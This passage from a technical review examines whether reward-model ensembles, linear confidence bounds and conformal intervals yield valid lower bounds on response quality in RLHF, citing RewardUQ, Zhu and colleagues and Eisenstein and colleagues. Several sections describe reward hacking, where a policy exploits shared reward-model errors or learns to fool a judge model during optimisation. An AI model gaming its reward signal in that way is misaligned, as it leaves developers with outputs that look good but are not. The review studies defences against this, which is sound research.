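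Reward-model ensembles come close to the linear case in practice. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trained ten linear heads on a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for half an epoch and used the variance of their scores as the uncertainty. Training linear heads with the usual loss is a convex problem, so some of that variance may only show that the heads had not finished converging. Nonlinear heads have many possible solutions, but *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026), which studies image classification, warns that they can still make highly correlated predictions when they share frozen features, labels and a loss.

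Unfreezing the network removes the exact counterexample but does not make the spread reliable. Gleave and Irving finetuned the entire network for every member and still found a weak correlation between disagreement and error. Ahmed and colleagues cite this result, yet they attribute the weak correlation in earlier work to linear heads on a shared backbone.

Bootstrapping restores some of the missing variation. In the length example with 400 labels, bootstrapped slopes would vary around 1.10 with a standard deviation of about 0.12. For the padded response, this gives a standard deviation of about 0.6 around an overestimate of 5.5. Subtracting two standard deviations still leaves an overestimate of more than 4. Resampling can't correct the preference for length, since every resampled dataset contains it.

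Bootstrapping can also make the ensemble members worse. Sluijterman and colleagues compared ordinary and bootstrapped ensembles on eight regression problems, and the coverage of the bootstrapped intervals was further from its target on all eight. Each bootstrapped member effectively learns from less data, and the error of the bootstrapped ensemble's average prediction was often about 20% larger.

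### Five scores from an unknown distribution

Now set the shared error aside and ask for much less: a bound on the score that a sixth member would give. If one knew the mean and standard deviation of all possible members, and their scores were normal, 84% of them would lie above the mean minus one deviation. With both estimated from five members, the figure falls to 79%. The calculation uses the fact that

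(mean − r₆)/(s·√(1 + 1/5))

follows a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. The mean minus one deviation lies below the sixth score whenever this ratio is less than 1/√1.2, or 0.91, and that has a probability of 79%. Raising it to 95% takes c = 2.34, which lowers B's score from 1.57 to −0.34.

The minimum achieves slightly better coverage here without assuming that the scores are normal. It requires only that the scores are continuous, so that ties have probability zero, and that the members are exchangeable, so that every ranking of them is equally likely. Each of six members then has the same chance of scoring lowest. The sixth scores below the other five with probability 1/6, so the minimum of those five is a lower bound for its score 5/6 of the time, or 83%. In general, the minimum of M members has coverage M/(M + 1), so 95% coverage requires 19 members.

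The mean minus a deviation has a much weaker guarantee when the shape is unknown. Cantelli's inequality states that, for any distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

P(score ≤ μ − cσ) ≤ 1/(1 + c²).

At c = 1 the right-hand side is 1/2, so the guaranteed coverage is only 50%, even when the mean and standard deviation are known exactly. This guarantee can't be improved. If half of all possible members give a response a score of 1 and half give it 3, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. The mean minus 0.99 standard deviations is then 1.01, and half the members score below it. Guaranteeing 95% coverage for every distribution of scores requires c = √19, or about 4.4.

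Five members are too few to determine the shape of the score distribution, and they give only a rough estimate of its spread. For normal scores, the variance estimate has a relative error of 71%, a figure that *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* also gives. If the true standard deviation of such scores is 1, the middle 90% of estimates from five-member ensembles fall between 0.42 and 1.54. Two equally uncertain responses can therefore receive penalties that differ by more than a factor of three. Reducing the relative error of the variance estimate to 10% would take about 200 members.

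### The condition on shared error

More members fix the problems of small samples, but they leave b where it was. As M grows, the average of the members' own errors goes to zero and the score approaches

r_true + b − c·s.

This lies at or below the true quality only if c·s ≥ b. The table shows how often the mean-minus-deviation score with c = 1 lies below the true quality for a fixed shared overestimate, when the members' own errors are normal:

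| Shared overestimate, in seed deviations | 5 members | 20 members | 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 45% | 48% | 49% |
| 1.5 | 16% | 3% | under 0.1% |

Adding members raises the coverage when the shared error is small compared with the spread and lowers it when the shared error is larger. With a shared overestimate of 1.5 seed deviations, the score of a five-member ensemble sometimes falls below the true quality by chance. With a hundred members, the score varies much less, so it is almost always too high.

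The multiplier c that the condition requires also differs between responses. If all members overrate response B by 2, its spread of 1.43 requires c ≥ 1.4. Response A has a spread of only 0.25, so the same overestimate requires c ≥ 8. Closer agreement between members shrinks the penalty, so a larger multiplier is needed to offset the same shared error.

Nobody can check the condition from the scores alone. B would get the same five scores whether its true quality was 3 and the members shared no error, or its true quality was 1 and they all overrated it by 2. Bounding b requires information from outside the ensemble, such as labels on similar responses or an assumption about the model.

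Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, illustrate the problem by training ten networks on noisy points from a function of one variable that oscillates rapidly on the left and is smooth on the right. The regularisation needed for training kept the networks from fitting the oscillations. Their errors there were similar, so their disagreement was low. Each network also predicted the noise in the data, and these predictions rose to account for the error. As a result, the ensemble's estimates on the left were high for label noise and low for epistemic uncertainty, when the noise was actually low and the epistemic uncertainty high.

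Jiménez and colleagues also trained networks on 20 independently drawn datasets, with ten seeds each, to see how much predictions vary when both the data and the seed change. The ensemble's spread was smaller than this variation, as were the spreads of the other methods they tested, including bootstrapping. They recommend treating such estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty that better data or models could remove. A penalty based on a lower bound may be too small to make the score conservative.

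Coverage is hard to measure on realistic problems because the true function is usually unknown. Sluijterman and colleagues therefore fitted random forests to eight standard regression datasets and treated the forests as the true functions. They then generated 100 new datasets for each problem and trained five small networks on each dataset. For each test input, they counted how often an 80% interval contained the true value. Their interval for an ordinary ensemble was the mean plus or minus 1.37 sample standard deviations. The root-mean-square difference between actual coverage and 80%, taken over test inputs, ranged from 8 percentage points on the best problem to 37 on the worst.

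The paper's method, which estimates the data variance separately, came closer to the target on seven of the eight problems. It still failed on inputs where all the networks shared a large bias. The paper describes this failure as a problem with ensembling in general.

### Choosing among many responses

Even a valid lower bound for one response stops being valid once someone uses it to pick a response. Suppose a developer has 64 responses to a prompt, each with a lower bound that holds 95% of the time, and the errors are independent. The 95% is pointwise coverage, which applies to a response fixed in advance. The probability that all 64 bounds hold, called simultaneous coverage, is 0.95⁶⁴, or 3.8%.

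Best-of-n uses only one of the 64 bounds, but the other 63 still matter because it selects the response with the highest bound, and an overestimate makes a response more likely to win. Suppose all 64 responses have a true quality of 0 and their means have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. A 95% bound subtracts 1.645 from each mean. The largest of the 64 errors averages about 2.3, so the winning bound averages about 0.7, which is above the true quality of 0. The winning response has the largest error, so its bound holds only if all 64 bounds hold. Its coverage is therefore also 3.8%.

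Independent errors are the bad case here. If one common error shifted all 64 scores equally, the bounds would hold or fail together and coverage would stay at 95%. Large differences in true quality also help, because the errors then rarely change which response wins. Real responses to one prompt lie somewhere between these cases.

Making every bound stricter can give simultaneous coverage. If each of the 64 bounds fails with probability at most 0.05/64, the chance that any of them fails is at most 5%, whatever the dependence between them. With normal errors and a known standard deviation, the multiplier rises from 1.645 to 3.16. With five members and an estimated standard deviation, the multiplier for predicting a sixth member rises from 2.34 to about 8.4, which would give response B a score of −9. Much of this increase comes from random variation in s, since the five members will agree by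 chance on some of the 64 responses.

Reinforcement learning makes this even harder because the policy keeps producing new responses during training, so there is no fixed list over which to divide the 5%.

### What the variance multiplier means

Because the effect of the variance multiplier λ depends on the scale of the scores, no fixed λ can stand for a confidence level.

Rewriting the penalty as a multiple of the standard deviation makes this concrete:

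λσ² = (λσ)·σ.

The implied multiplier on the standard deviation is c = λσ, which differs from response to response. With λ = 0.5 and population standard deviations, it is 0.11 for response A and 0.64 for response B. If the members were normally distributed with known mean and standard deviation, 55% of them would lie above A's score and 74% above B's. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the ranking by mean unchanged but raises the multipliers to 1.1 and 6.4. With the same λ, 87% of members would then lie above A's score and practically all of them above B's.

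Developers can change the scale unintentionally, because noisier labels shrink the score differences. For example, flipping a quarter of the labels at random reduces a difference of 2.9 to 1.0. If the spread shrinks in proportion, a λ tuned on the clean labels corresponds to a multiplier c only a third as large on the noisy ones. Setting c directly avoids this problem because c has no units.

### The same penalty in offline reinforcement learning

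Researchers have used ensemble penalties for years in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy from a fixed record of past actions and can't try new ones. The agent usually learns a Q-function, which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Training fits Q(s, a) to a target, the immediate reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state and action. A policy that maximises Q then favours actions whose value is overestimated, much as a language model exploits a reward model's errors.

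Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, studied where in this process to subtract the standard deviation. They compared two designs:

- **Independent targets.** Each member computes targets from its own estimates. The penalty enters only at the end, when the policy uses the mean minus the deviation.
- **Shared targets.** All members train towards the same target, which already contains the mean minus the deviation for the next step. This was the usual choice in earlier work.

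They derived the resulting penalties for infinitely wide networks, whose training one can describe exactly. In that limit, a fixed matrix C measures how similar each next state and action is to those in the data, and K = 1 + γC + γ²C² + … carries values back along the recorded paths. Write g_m for the part of member m's estimate that comes from its random starting weights. After many rounds, the amounts subtracted are

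independent targets: √E[(K g_m)²]

shared targets: K √E[g_m²],

with the squares and roots taken entry by entry. The expression for independent targets is a root of an average square, so it can't be negative. The one for shared targets multiplies positive deviations by K, and K can have negative entries. Suppose that two state-action pairs have deviations of 0.1 and 1.0, and that K's row for the first pair is (1, −0.5). Shared targets give that pair a penalty of 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, and subtracting it raises the value by 0.4. Independent targets give a penalty of 0.51 if the two parts are uncorrelated.

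To check that this can happen outside infinite-network theory, Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated linear models on small random problems with 25 recorded steps each. In 221 of 1,000 runs, the shared-target penalty was a bonus for at least one state and action, giving a value above the unpenalised estimate even though the formula subtracts a standard deviation.

They write that independent targets always give pessimistic estimates. "Pessimistic" here means below the ensemble's own average, since the derivation does not use the true value. The reversal has no direct counterpart in reward models trained on comparisons, because their labels come from people rather than from the members' own penalised estimates.

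The choice of targets greatly affected benchmark results, although the implementations differed by only two lines of code. On simulated walking robots, subtracting the standard deviation in shared targets did worse with four members than using no ensemble. Taking the minimum in shared targets matched the independent design with four members, but with 64 its scores dropped significantly on 7 of 12 datasets. In mazes where a four-legged robot receives a reward only at the goal, both shared designs failed completely with 4 and with 64 members. On the two largest mazes, the independent design scored 46.8 and 58.2 with four members and 72.6 and 71.4 with 64, compared with 39.6 and 47.5 for the best earlier method.

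Ensembles with separate heads on one shared network trained about eight times as fast as 64 separate networks, but in the mazes they failed for most settings.

None of this required a valid lower bound. Ghasemipour and colleagues tuned c for each task, choosing between 4 and 8 in the mazes, and they advise trying smaller values afterwards to see whether the policy improves. They also tuned a second penalty that lowers the value of actions unlike those in the data. They found it could be necessary when the data covered only a narrow range of behaviour, because the ensemble members then had too little data to make accurate predictions about other actions. They did not measure how often the penalised values were below the true ones.

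The best reply to the objections above is that a policy only needs the penalty to improve the ranking. Suppose a bad response has a true quality of 0, a mean score of 3 and a spread of 1, and a good one has a true quality of 2, a mean score of 2 and a spread of 0.2. Ranking by the mean picks the bad response. Subtracting c times the spread picks the good one for any c above 1.25, while a valid lower bound for the bad response would need c ≥ 3. At c = 1.5 the scores are 1.5 and 1.7, so the choice is right even though the bad response's score is 1.5 too high. The gains that Coste and colleagues measured from penalising variance can arise in the same way. But the reply applies only to comparisons. If the bad response were the only candidate and the developer released anything that scored above 1, it would be released with its score of 1.5.

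## Lower bounds under stated assumptions, and how well reward intervals are calibrated

A developer who releases every response above some score needs that score to be a lower bound on quality. Two methods give such a bound under explicit assumptions. The first assumes that the reward is a linear function of known features and calculates how far the fitted weights can be from the true ones. The second, conformal prediction, measures a reward model's errors on responses of known quality and assumes that its error on a new response comes from the same distribution.

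### A confidence region for linear weights

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved a bound for the linear case. It needs four assumptions:

1. The true reward is θ*·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a known vector of d features and θ* is one fixed vector of weights. In a language model, φ could be the output of the pretrained network without its last layer.
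2. Features and weights have limited size, so no score difference exceeds a known maximum.
3. People choose with Bradley-Terry probabilities, independently for each pair.
4. The pairs come from an existing dataset, so earlier labels don't influence which pairs come later.

N is the number of labelled pairs, zᵢ is the difference in features between the two responses in pair i, and S, the data covariance, is the average of zᵢzᵢᵀ. The weights with the lowest average loss are θ̂. How far θ̂ can be from θ* depends on how sharply the loss curves and how noisy the labels are.

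The curvature comes from the slope of σ, which is 0.25 at an even chance and 0.045 at a score difference of 3. Let h be the slope at the maximum difference, where it is smallest. The loss at θ̂ is then at least

loss(θ*) + g·(θ̂ − θ*) + (h/2)(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀS(θ̂ − θ*),

where g is the gradient at θ*. But θ̂ minimises the loss, so its loss can't exceed loss(θ*), and the last term can't exceed −g·(θ̂ − θ*). The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

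(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀS(θ̂ − θ*) ≤ (4/h²) gᵀS⁻¹g.

At the true weights, g consists only of label noise. The expected value of gᵀS⁻¹g is at most d/(4N), so the left-hand side is at most d/(h²N) on average.

The true weights therefore probably lie in an ellipsoid around θ̂, which contains every θ with √((θ − θ̂)ᵀS(θ − θ̂)) ≤ γ. (This γ is a radius, not the discount factor of the previous section.) Zhu and colleagues prove that the ellipsoid contains θ* with probability at least 1 − δ if

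γ = C√((d + log(1/δ))/(h²N)),

where C is an unspecified constant. This version requires S to be invertible. If it isn't, they add a small multiple of the identity matrix and enlarge the radius.

For a feature vector z, the lowest score that any weights in the ellipsoid give is

θ̂·z − γ√(zᵀS⁻¹z).

The square root is the feature norm under the inverse data covariance. It is large when the labelled pairs rarely differed in the direction of z.

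Suppose there are 10,000 labelled pairs. In 9,900 of them one response is 100 words longer, and in the other 100 one response has an extra citation. The fitted weights are 1.0 for the length and 1.5 for the citation. The feature norms are 1.005 for the length and 10 for the citation, which is larger because people compared citations so rarely. Large-sample theory gives γ ≈ 0.063 for 95% coverage, so the lower bounds are 0.94 for the length and 0.87 for the citation. The citation has the higher estimate but the smaller lower bound. Linear ensemble members trained to convergence would have no spread on either feature.

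If the ellipsoid contains θ*, the bounds hold for all possible responses at once, so they remain valid even if best-of-n or reinforcement learning selects the response with the largest error.

This strong guarantee can require a very large penalty. If score differences in the same example can reach 3, applying Markov's inequality to the average above gives a radius of 1.4 for 95% coverage. That is 22 times the large-sample value, and it lowers the bound for the citation to about −12.5. A sharper inequality reduces the extra radius needed for high confidence, but it doesn't remove the factor 1/h, which grows almost sevenfold if differences can reach 5 instead of 3.

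### What the pessimistic policy guarantees

Zhu and colleagues choose the policy π̂ with the highest lower bound. For each policy π, they average the features of its responses over the prompts, subtract a reference vector v, and compute the lower bound for the result. Because they average first, one set of worst-case weights applies to all the prompts, which is less pessimistic than penalising each response separately.

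Write J for a policy's true average reward relative to v, and L for its lower bound. For the best policy π*, with average features z* after subtracting v, the guarantee follows from

J(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π*) ≥ J(π*) − 2γ√(z*ᵀS⁻¹z*).

The first step holds because L is a lower bound, and the second because π̂ maximizes L. The third holds because the estimate for π* can be too low by as much as the penalty, and L then subtracts the penalty as well. The loss therefore depends on how well the labelled pairs represent the best policy's responses. Bad responses that nobody compared don't add to the loss, because their penalties lower L for policies that produce them.

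Choosing the policy with the highest estimate has no such protection. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which that policy loses at least 0.1 in expected reward for every dataset size N above one. The pessimistic policy's loss there falls in proportion to 1/√N. They also prove that when the data represent the best policy well, no method can improve on the pessimistic one by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

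The reference vector v is necessary because comparisons don't determine a score's zero point. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them provides no information about the first weight, so the norm of (1, 1) grows without limit as the added multiple of the identity shrinks. Subtracting v = (1, 0) from (1, 1) leaves (0, 1), whose norm is at most 1. They suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

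A later paper, *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025), points out that requiring data on every possible response is stricter than necessary, because the KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. The paper assumes only that the data represent the policies within a certain KL divergence of that point.

### A missing feature

The proof fails if the reward depends on something that φ leaves out, because no weight vector then produces the true rewards. In the previous section's length example, 500 words of padding raise a response's score by 5.5, although the true difference in quality is zero. The large-sample 95% lower bound on the difference is 4.5 with 400 labels and 5.4 with 40,000. More labels shrink the penalty but not the error, so the bound moves further from the truth.

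Developers also usually finetune the whole network, which changes φ during training. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not apply directly to neural networks. They suggest heuristic forms of pessimism instead, and argue that their analysis gives a reason for penalties that keep a policy close to its starting model. This supports the KL penalty as a form of caution, but it doesn't make a penalised score a confidence bound.

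### A bound from 99 graded responses

Conformal prediction avoids the linear assumption by measuring the reward model's errors directly. Suppose that a developer has a trained reward model and 99 responses that it did not see in training, each with a known true quality, perhaps from careful expert grading. To get a 95% lower bound for a new response:

1. For each of the 99 responses, subtract the true quality from the reward model's score. The result is the overestimate.
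2. Sort the overestimates and take the one at position ⌈(99 + 1) × 0.95⌉ = 95.
3. Subtract it from the new response's score.

Response B from the five-member example has a mean score of 3.00, so if the 95th smallest overestimate is 1.9, its lower bound is 3.00 − 1.9 = 1.10.

The bound assumes exchangeability, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) define in *LatentCP-DPO* as a joint distribution that stays the same when the calibration examples and the new one are reordered. The new overestimate is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. The bound fails only if that overestimate ranks 96th or higher, which has a 5% probability. The same ranking argument gave the coverage of an ensemble's minimum earlier, but here it applies to errors against true quality. If all members overrate every response by 2, the calibration overestimates also rise by 2, so the bound subtracts 2 more.

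This is the split version, which fixes the reward model before calibration. *Conformal bandits* (2025) notes that the full version is too slow for online learning.

The 95% coverage is an average over calibration sets and new responses. For a particular calibration set of 99, the actual coverage will usually be between 91% and 98%. Coverage can also differ greatly between kinds of response. If the bound always holds for the easiest 90% of responses and holds half the time for the rest, overall coverage is still 95%.

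A second limitation is that the procedure subtracts the same 1.9 from every response's score, which helps a developer decide whether to release a response but can't change which of two responses ranks higher. Dividing each overestimate by the ensemble's standard deviation for that response before sorting makes the penalty vary. If the 95th smallest ratio is 2.4, the bound is the mean minus 2.4 standard deviations, which gives 1.50 for response A and −0.43 for B.

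Calibration can therefore supply a justified value of c for the mean-minus-deviation score. But the same c applies to every response, so it can be far too small where the ensemble members share an error, even when the average coverage is correct.

### Bounds after the policy changes

Training a policy breaks exchangeability because the new responses no longer come from the same distribution as the calibration responses. Best-of-n sampling also breaks it, even without training. In both cases, reward overestimates tend to be larger on the new responses than on the calibration responses.

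Reweighting can correct for the change if one knows how much likelier each response has become. Give calibration response i the weight

wᵢ = π(yᵢ|xᵢ)/π₀(yᵢ|xᵢ),

where π₀ produced the calibration responses and π is the trained policy. The new response gets a weight by the same formula, but one places it at an infinite overestimate because its error is unknown. The amount to subtract is the smallest overestimate at which the weights up to that point make up 95% of the total.

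The guarantee requires the same prompt distribution as before, and π must produce only responses that π₀ could also have produced. Even then, the bound is often useless. Suppose that the 99 calibration weights average 1. If the new response's weight is above 5.2, it makes up more than 5% of the total, and the lower bound is minus infinity. Ratios for long texts easily exceed this. If training makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the response becomes about 17,000 times more likely. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) says that such quantities are difficult to evaluate in high-dimensional spaces, and that this has held back the practical use of conformal methods under distribution shift.

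*Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem by replacing the full text with a short description. A frozen judge model assigns each response to one of a limited number of states, and a small model predicts the reward from the state. At every training step, a classifier learns to tell apart the states of current responses and those of the original ones. Its predicted odds, adjusted for the two sample sizes, serve as the weights.

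This makes the weights much more stable, but it also assumes that responses in the same state have roughly the same distribution of true rewards before and after training. A policy that learns to fool the judge violates this assumption. For example, if 90% of answers with apparently sound reasoning are correct before training but only 60% are correct after, the states look the same, so the weights do not change.

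Lee and colleagues tested coverage on a synthetic task in which GPT-2, a small language model, picks one of several candidates with a hidden ranking. The target coverage was 90%, and the intervals contained the true reward about 93% of the time, with an average width of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is good evidence that the method can work under a moderate shift. However, the 93% is an average over all of training, so coverage could have been lower near the end, when the policy had moved furthest.

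### Bounds from preference labels alone

Developers rarely know a response's true quality, and most preference datasets contain only choices. Liu and colleagues show how to derive a bound on a reward difference from those choices, provided that the Bradley-Terry model is correct. They start with a conformal set for the label, which can contain "first response preferred", "second response preferred" or both. Suppose that this set omits the actual label at most 1% of the time. By Markov's inequality, at most 10% of pairs can have a true reward difference that gives the omitted label a probability above 10%. If the set contains only "first response preferred", one can therefore conclude, at a 90% level, that the first response's reward is higher by at least log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2.

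If the label set has a miss rate of α₀ and the lower bound on the reward difference has a miss rate of α, the bound is log((α − α₀)/α₀). If the set contains both labels, there is no bound.

Label noise is the main obstacle. When choices are as noisy as in Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project, prediction sets that miss only 1% of the labels must include both options for most pairs. Pairs without a bound also count as successes, so if only 20% of pairs get one, half of those bounds can be wrong without violating the 90% guarantee.

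The guarantee also weakens when the Bradley-Terry model gets choice probabilities wrong. Let Δ be the average gap between the true choice probability and the Bradley-Terry probability. Liu and colleagues prove that the miss rate for the reward difference is at most α(1 + Δ/α₀). With the values above, a gap of 2 percentage points raises this limit from 10% to 30%, and a gap of 9 points raises it to 100%, which guarantees nothing.

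In their language-model experiments, Liu and colleagues used rankings of six responses, with α = 0.30 and α₀ = 0.20. For a single comparison, those settings would give a bound of −0.69, too weak to show which response is better. They trained policies against the worst case within the resulting sets and reached 66.6% accuracy on pairs, compared with 66.5% for ordinary direct preference optimisation. They also prove that the sets can introduce a bias that adding more unlabelled prompts can't remove. Other work, such as *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (2026), uses conformal prediction to weight the preference data during training rather than to bound rewards.

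### Four kinds of interval in RewardUQ

Most practical reward intervals come with none of these guarantees, so one has to test them. *RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating a reward r and its uncertainty u:

- an ensemble of 20 small scoring networks on one frozen language model
- an ensemble of eight LoRA members
- dropout applied 20 times to a policy trained by direct preference optimisation, with its implicit rewards as scores
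- a Bayesian linear head, with one set of weights on frozen features and a normal distribution around them.

Each method's interval is r ± c·u. For the ensembles, u is the standard deviation of the members' scores. For the Bayesian head, u is √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H is the sum, over labelled pairs, of the outer product of each feature difference with itself, plus a multiple of the identity for the prior. Apart from the prior term, this u is the feature norm from Zhu and colleagues' bound divided by √N.

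The multipliers do not come from a proof, however. *RewardUQ* uses c = 2 for the small-network ensemble and for dropout, and c = 0.5 for the Bayesian head. Its version of H also gives every pair a weight of 1, whereas the correct calculation weights each pair by the slope of σ, which is at most 0.25. Where labels outweigh the prior, u is therefore at most half the approximate posterior standard deviation. With c = 0.5, the interval then extends at most a quarter of that standard deviation on each side, which covers at most about 20% of a normal distribution.

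The comparison measures both accuracy and calibration. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. The ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones:

CT/(a + 0.2(1 − a)) − CF/((1 − a) + 0.2a),

where a is the accuracy, and CT and CF are the shares of all predictions that are confident and correct or confident and wrong. Suppose that a model is right 80% of the time. If its intervals have no width, every prediction is confident, and it scores 0.40. With wider intervals that leave 50% of predictions confident and correct and 5% confident and wrong, it scores 0.46.

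For calibration, *RewardUQ* turns the intervals into upper and lower bounds on the probability that people prefer one response, by the formula that Melikidze and colleagues also use. It groups comparisons by their lower bounds and computes the expected bound calibration error (EBCE):

EBCE = Σ (share of comparisons in the group) × max(average lower bound − observed frequency, 0).

A group adds to the error only if its average lower bound is higher than how often people preferred the response. The calculation includes every pair in both orders, so the upper bounds give the same result. The expected calibration error (ECE) instead compares the predicted probabilities with the observed frequencies.

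*RewardUQ* tuned each method on UltraFeedback, choosing the settings with the highest ranking score among those with an ECE of at most 0.05 and an EBCE of at most 0.01. It trained the methods on three preference datasets, with language models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, though LoRA and dropout required too much compute above 4 billion. It then tested them on RewardBench, a set of comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning.

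The Bayesian head had the best ranking score in most settings, but the small-network ensemble beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that use frozen features did much better when they started from Skywork models, which were already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. With general-purpose Qwen 3 models, they did worse than LoRA and dropout, which adapt the network to the task. Many earlier ensembles started from general-purpose models, so part of their weakness may come from the features.

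Gains in the ranking score shrank as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. Confident wrong predictions became less common, but more slowly than confident correct ones became more common.

The bounds looked well calibrated. For the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 models trained on UltraFeedback, EBCE was below 0.01 on RewardBench for every method. Across all settings, it was typically below 0.04, though it rose sharply for the small-network ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model.

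### Why a low bound error does not show coverage

EBCE can be low even when many lower bounds are invalid. Suppose 100 comparisons all have a lower bound of 0.60 on the probability that people prefer the first response. The true probability is 0.95 for half of them and 0.45 for the other half. Overall, people prefer the first response about 70% of the time, which is above 0.60, so the group adds nothing to EBCE. Yet the bound is wrong for 50 of the 100 comparisons. One label per comparison isn't enough to detect this, because a single choice doesn't establish whether the probability was 0.45 or 0.95.

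EBCE is also a poor guide to the width of the intervals. If the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies in every group, EBCE is zero even with c = 0. This may be why the Bayesian head could pass with such narrow intervals. Another reason is that the probability bounds add the half-widths of both responses, which makes them wider than an interval for one score. At the other extreme, EBCE is also zero if the lower bound is zero for every comparison.

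*RewardUQ* evaluates the uncertainty estimates without optimising any policy against these scores, to keep the evaluation separate from the complications of policy training. The results therefore apply to a fixed set of responses, and optimisation could produce responses on which the same intervals fail.

### Deep ensembles against conformal intervals

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares ensembles directly with conformal methods. Its reward model predicts several quantiles of the reward for each response. An interval consists of neighbouring ranges between those quantiles, and calibration determines how many. The interval is wide when the predicted quantiles are far apart, so the uncertainty differs between responses.

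They tested the methods on three datasets of responses with numerical ratings. For each method, they selected the half of the test responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty and measured how well the method predicted the ratings in that half. The table shows R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain, followed by the mean squared error.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
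|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.357 / 0.611 | 0.563 / 1.481 | 0.850 / 0.173 |
| Split conformal prediction | 0.378 / 0.544 | 0.609 / 1.345 | 0.866 / 0.159 |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 0.409 / 0.432 | 0.623 / 0.406 | 0.881 / 0.147 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.395 / 0.433 | 0.632 / 0.473 | 0.881 / 0.110 |
| Pan and colleagues' method | 0.543 / 0.387 | 0.794 / 0.383 | 0.985 / 0.013 |

The deep ensemble did better than random selection on every dataset, so its disagreement contained some information. It performed about as well as conformalised quantile regression, an older method that also calibrates predicted quantiles. Split conformal prediction did only slightly better than a random half, as expected, because its standard form gives every response an interval of the same width and so can't rank them.

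The squared errors make the ensemble look better than it was. On UltraFeedback, the error on the half it picked was 68% lower than on a random half, but R² rose only from 0.563 to 0.632. Together, the errors and R² values imply that the ratings had a variance of about 3.4 in the random half and 1.3 in the ensemble's half. Much of the improvement therefore came from picking responses with similar ratings, which are easier to predict. Pan and colleagues' method had a lower error than the ensemble even though the ratings in the half it picked varied more, with a variance of about 1.9. The methods also make different predictions, so comparing their errors doesn't isolate the quality of their uncertainty estimates.

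Pan and colleagues prove marginal coverage for their reward intervals under exchangeability but report no measured coverage rates. They claim in the abstract to reduce reward hacking, but their experiments use only fixed datasets, and they concede that a severe shift during policy optimisation may make the intervals unreliable. They propose giving responses with wide intervals less influence during training.

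Lee and colleagues tried that proposal on their synthetic task, using intervals corrected for distribution shift. The intervals contained the true reward 94% of the time, but the policy picked the best candidate in only 20% of cases, the lowest of eight methods. Their own method, which compares the intervals in pairs, reached 39%. Using the midpoint of each interval as the reward gave 32% and using either end gave 30%, with results varying widely across the three seeds. The intervals on this task probably had similar widths, in which case using the lower end instead of the midpoint subtracts nearly the same amount from every response's reward and barely changes the training signal.

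## Errors shared by reward models with different pretraining seeds

An interval that is well calibrated on a fixed set of responses can fail once someone trains a policy against the scores, because the policy learns to write new kinds of responses. An ensemble protects against this only if its members disagree about those responses. Members finetuned from one pretrained network may agree, because they all start with the same representation of text. Gleave and Irving suggested pretraining several language models separately, and Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether doing so solves the problem.

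### Twenty-five reward models per task

They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The seed set the starting weights and determined which sample of web text the network saw. They then finetuned each network five times for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size:

- **Reddit summaries**, with the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected.
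- **Helpfulness**, with human comparisons between replies from a digital assistant.
- **Factual summaries** of news articles. These reward models judge whether the article supports the summary, and they learned this from labelled examples rather than comparisons.

Every ensemble had five members. A pretrain ensemble contained one reward model from each pretraining run, and a finetune ensemble contained five from the same run.

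Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated the results with two automatic evaluators. One was T5-XXL, a larger model finetuned on the same data as the reward models. They worried that it might share the reward models' errors, so they also prompted PaLM-2-Large, a general language model that had not seen the preference data, to choose the better of two responses. They ran the prompt eight times with the responses in each order and took the majority answer.

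### Agreement on held-out data and on optimised outputs

The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. At the largest size, they correctly predicted the human choice between Reddit summaries 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points between models. The standard deviation never exceeded 1.2 points for any task or size.

The models differed much more on the responses that best-of-n selected. Eisenstein and colleagues used one reward model to pick the best of 64 summaries, then scored its choice with the others. By its own scores, a 3-billion-parameter model's choices were on average 2.21 points better than a single random summary. The improvement was 1.96 points (89% as much) when scored by models from the same pretraining run and 1.68 points (76%) when scored by models from other runs. For 220-million-parameter models the shares were 94% and 80%,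 so the difference between pretraining runs persisted at the larger size.

A reward model from the same pretraining run therefore detects less than half as much of the overestimate as a model from another run does. Even models from other runs probably miss part of it, because all 25 were trained on the same labels.

When choosing from 64 summaries, two of the largest models picked the same one 26% of the time if they came from different pretraining runs and 43% of the time if they came from the same run. Chance agreement would be 1.6%.

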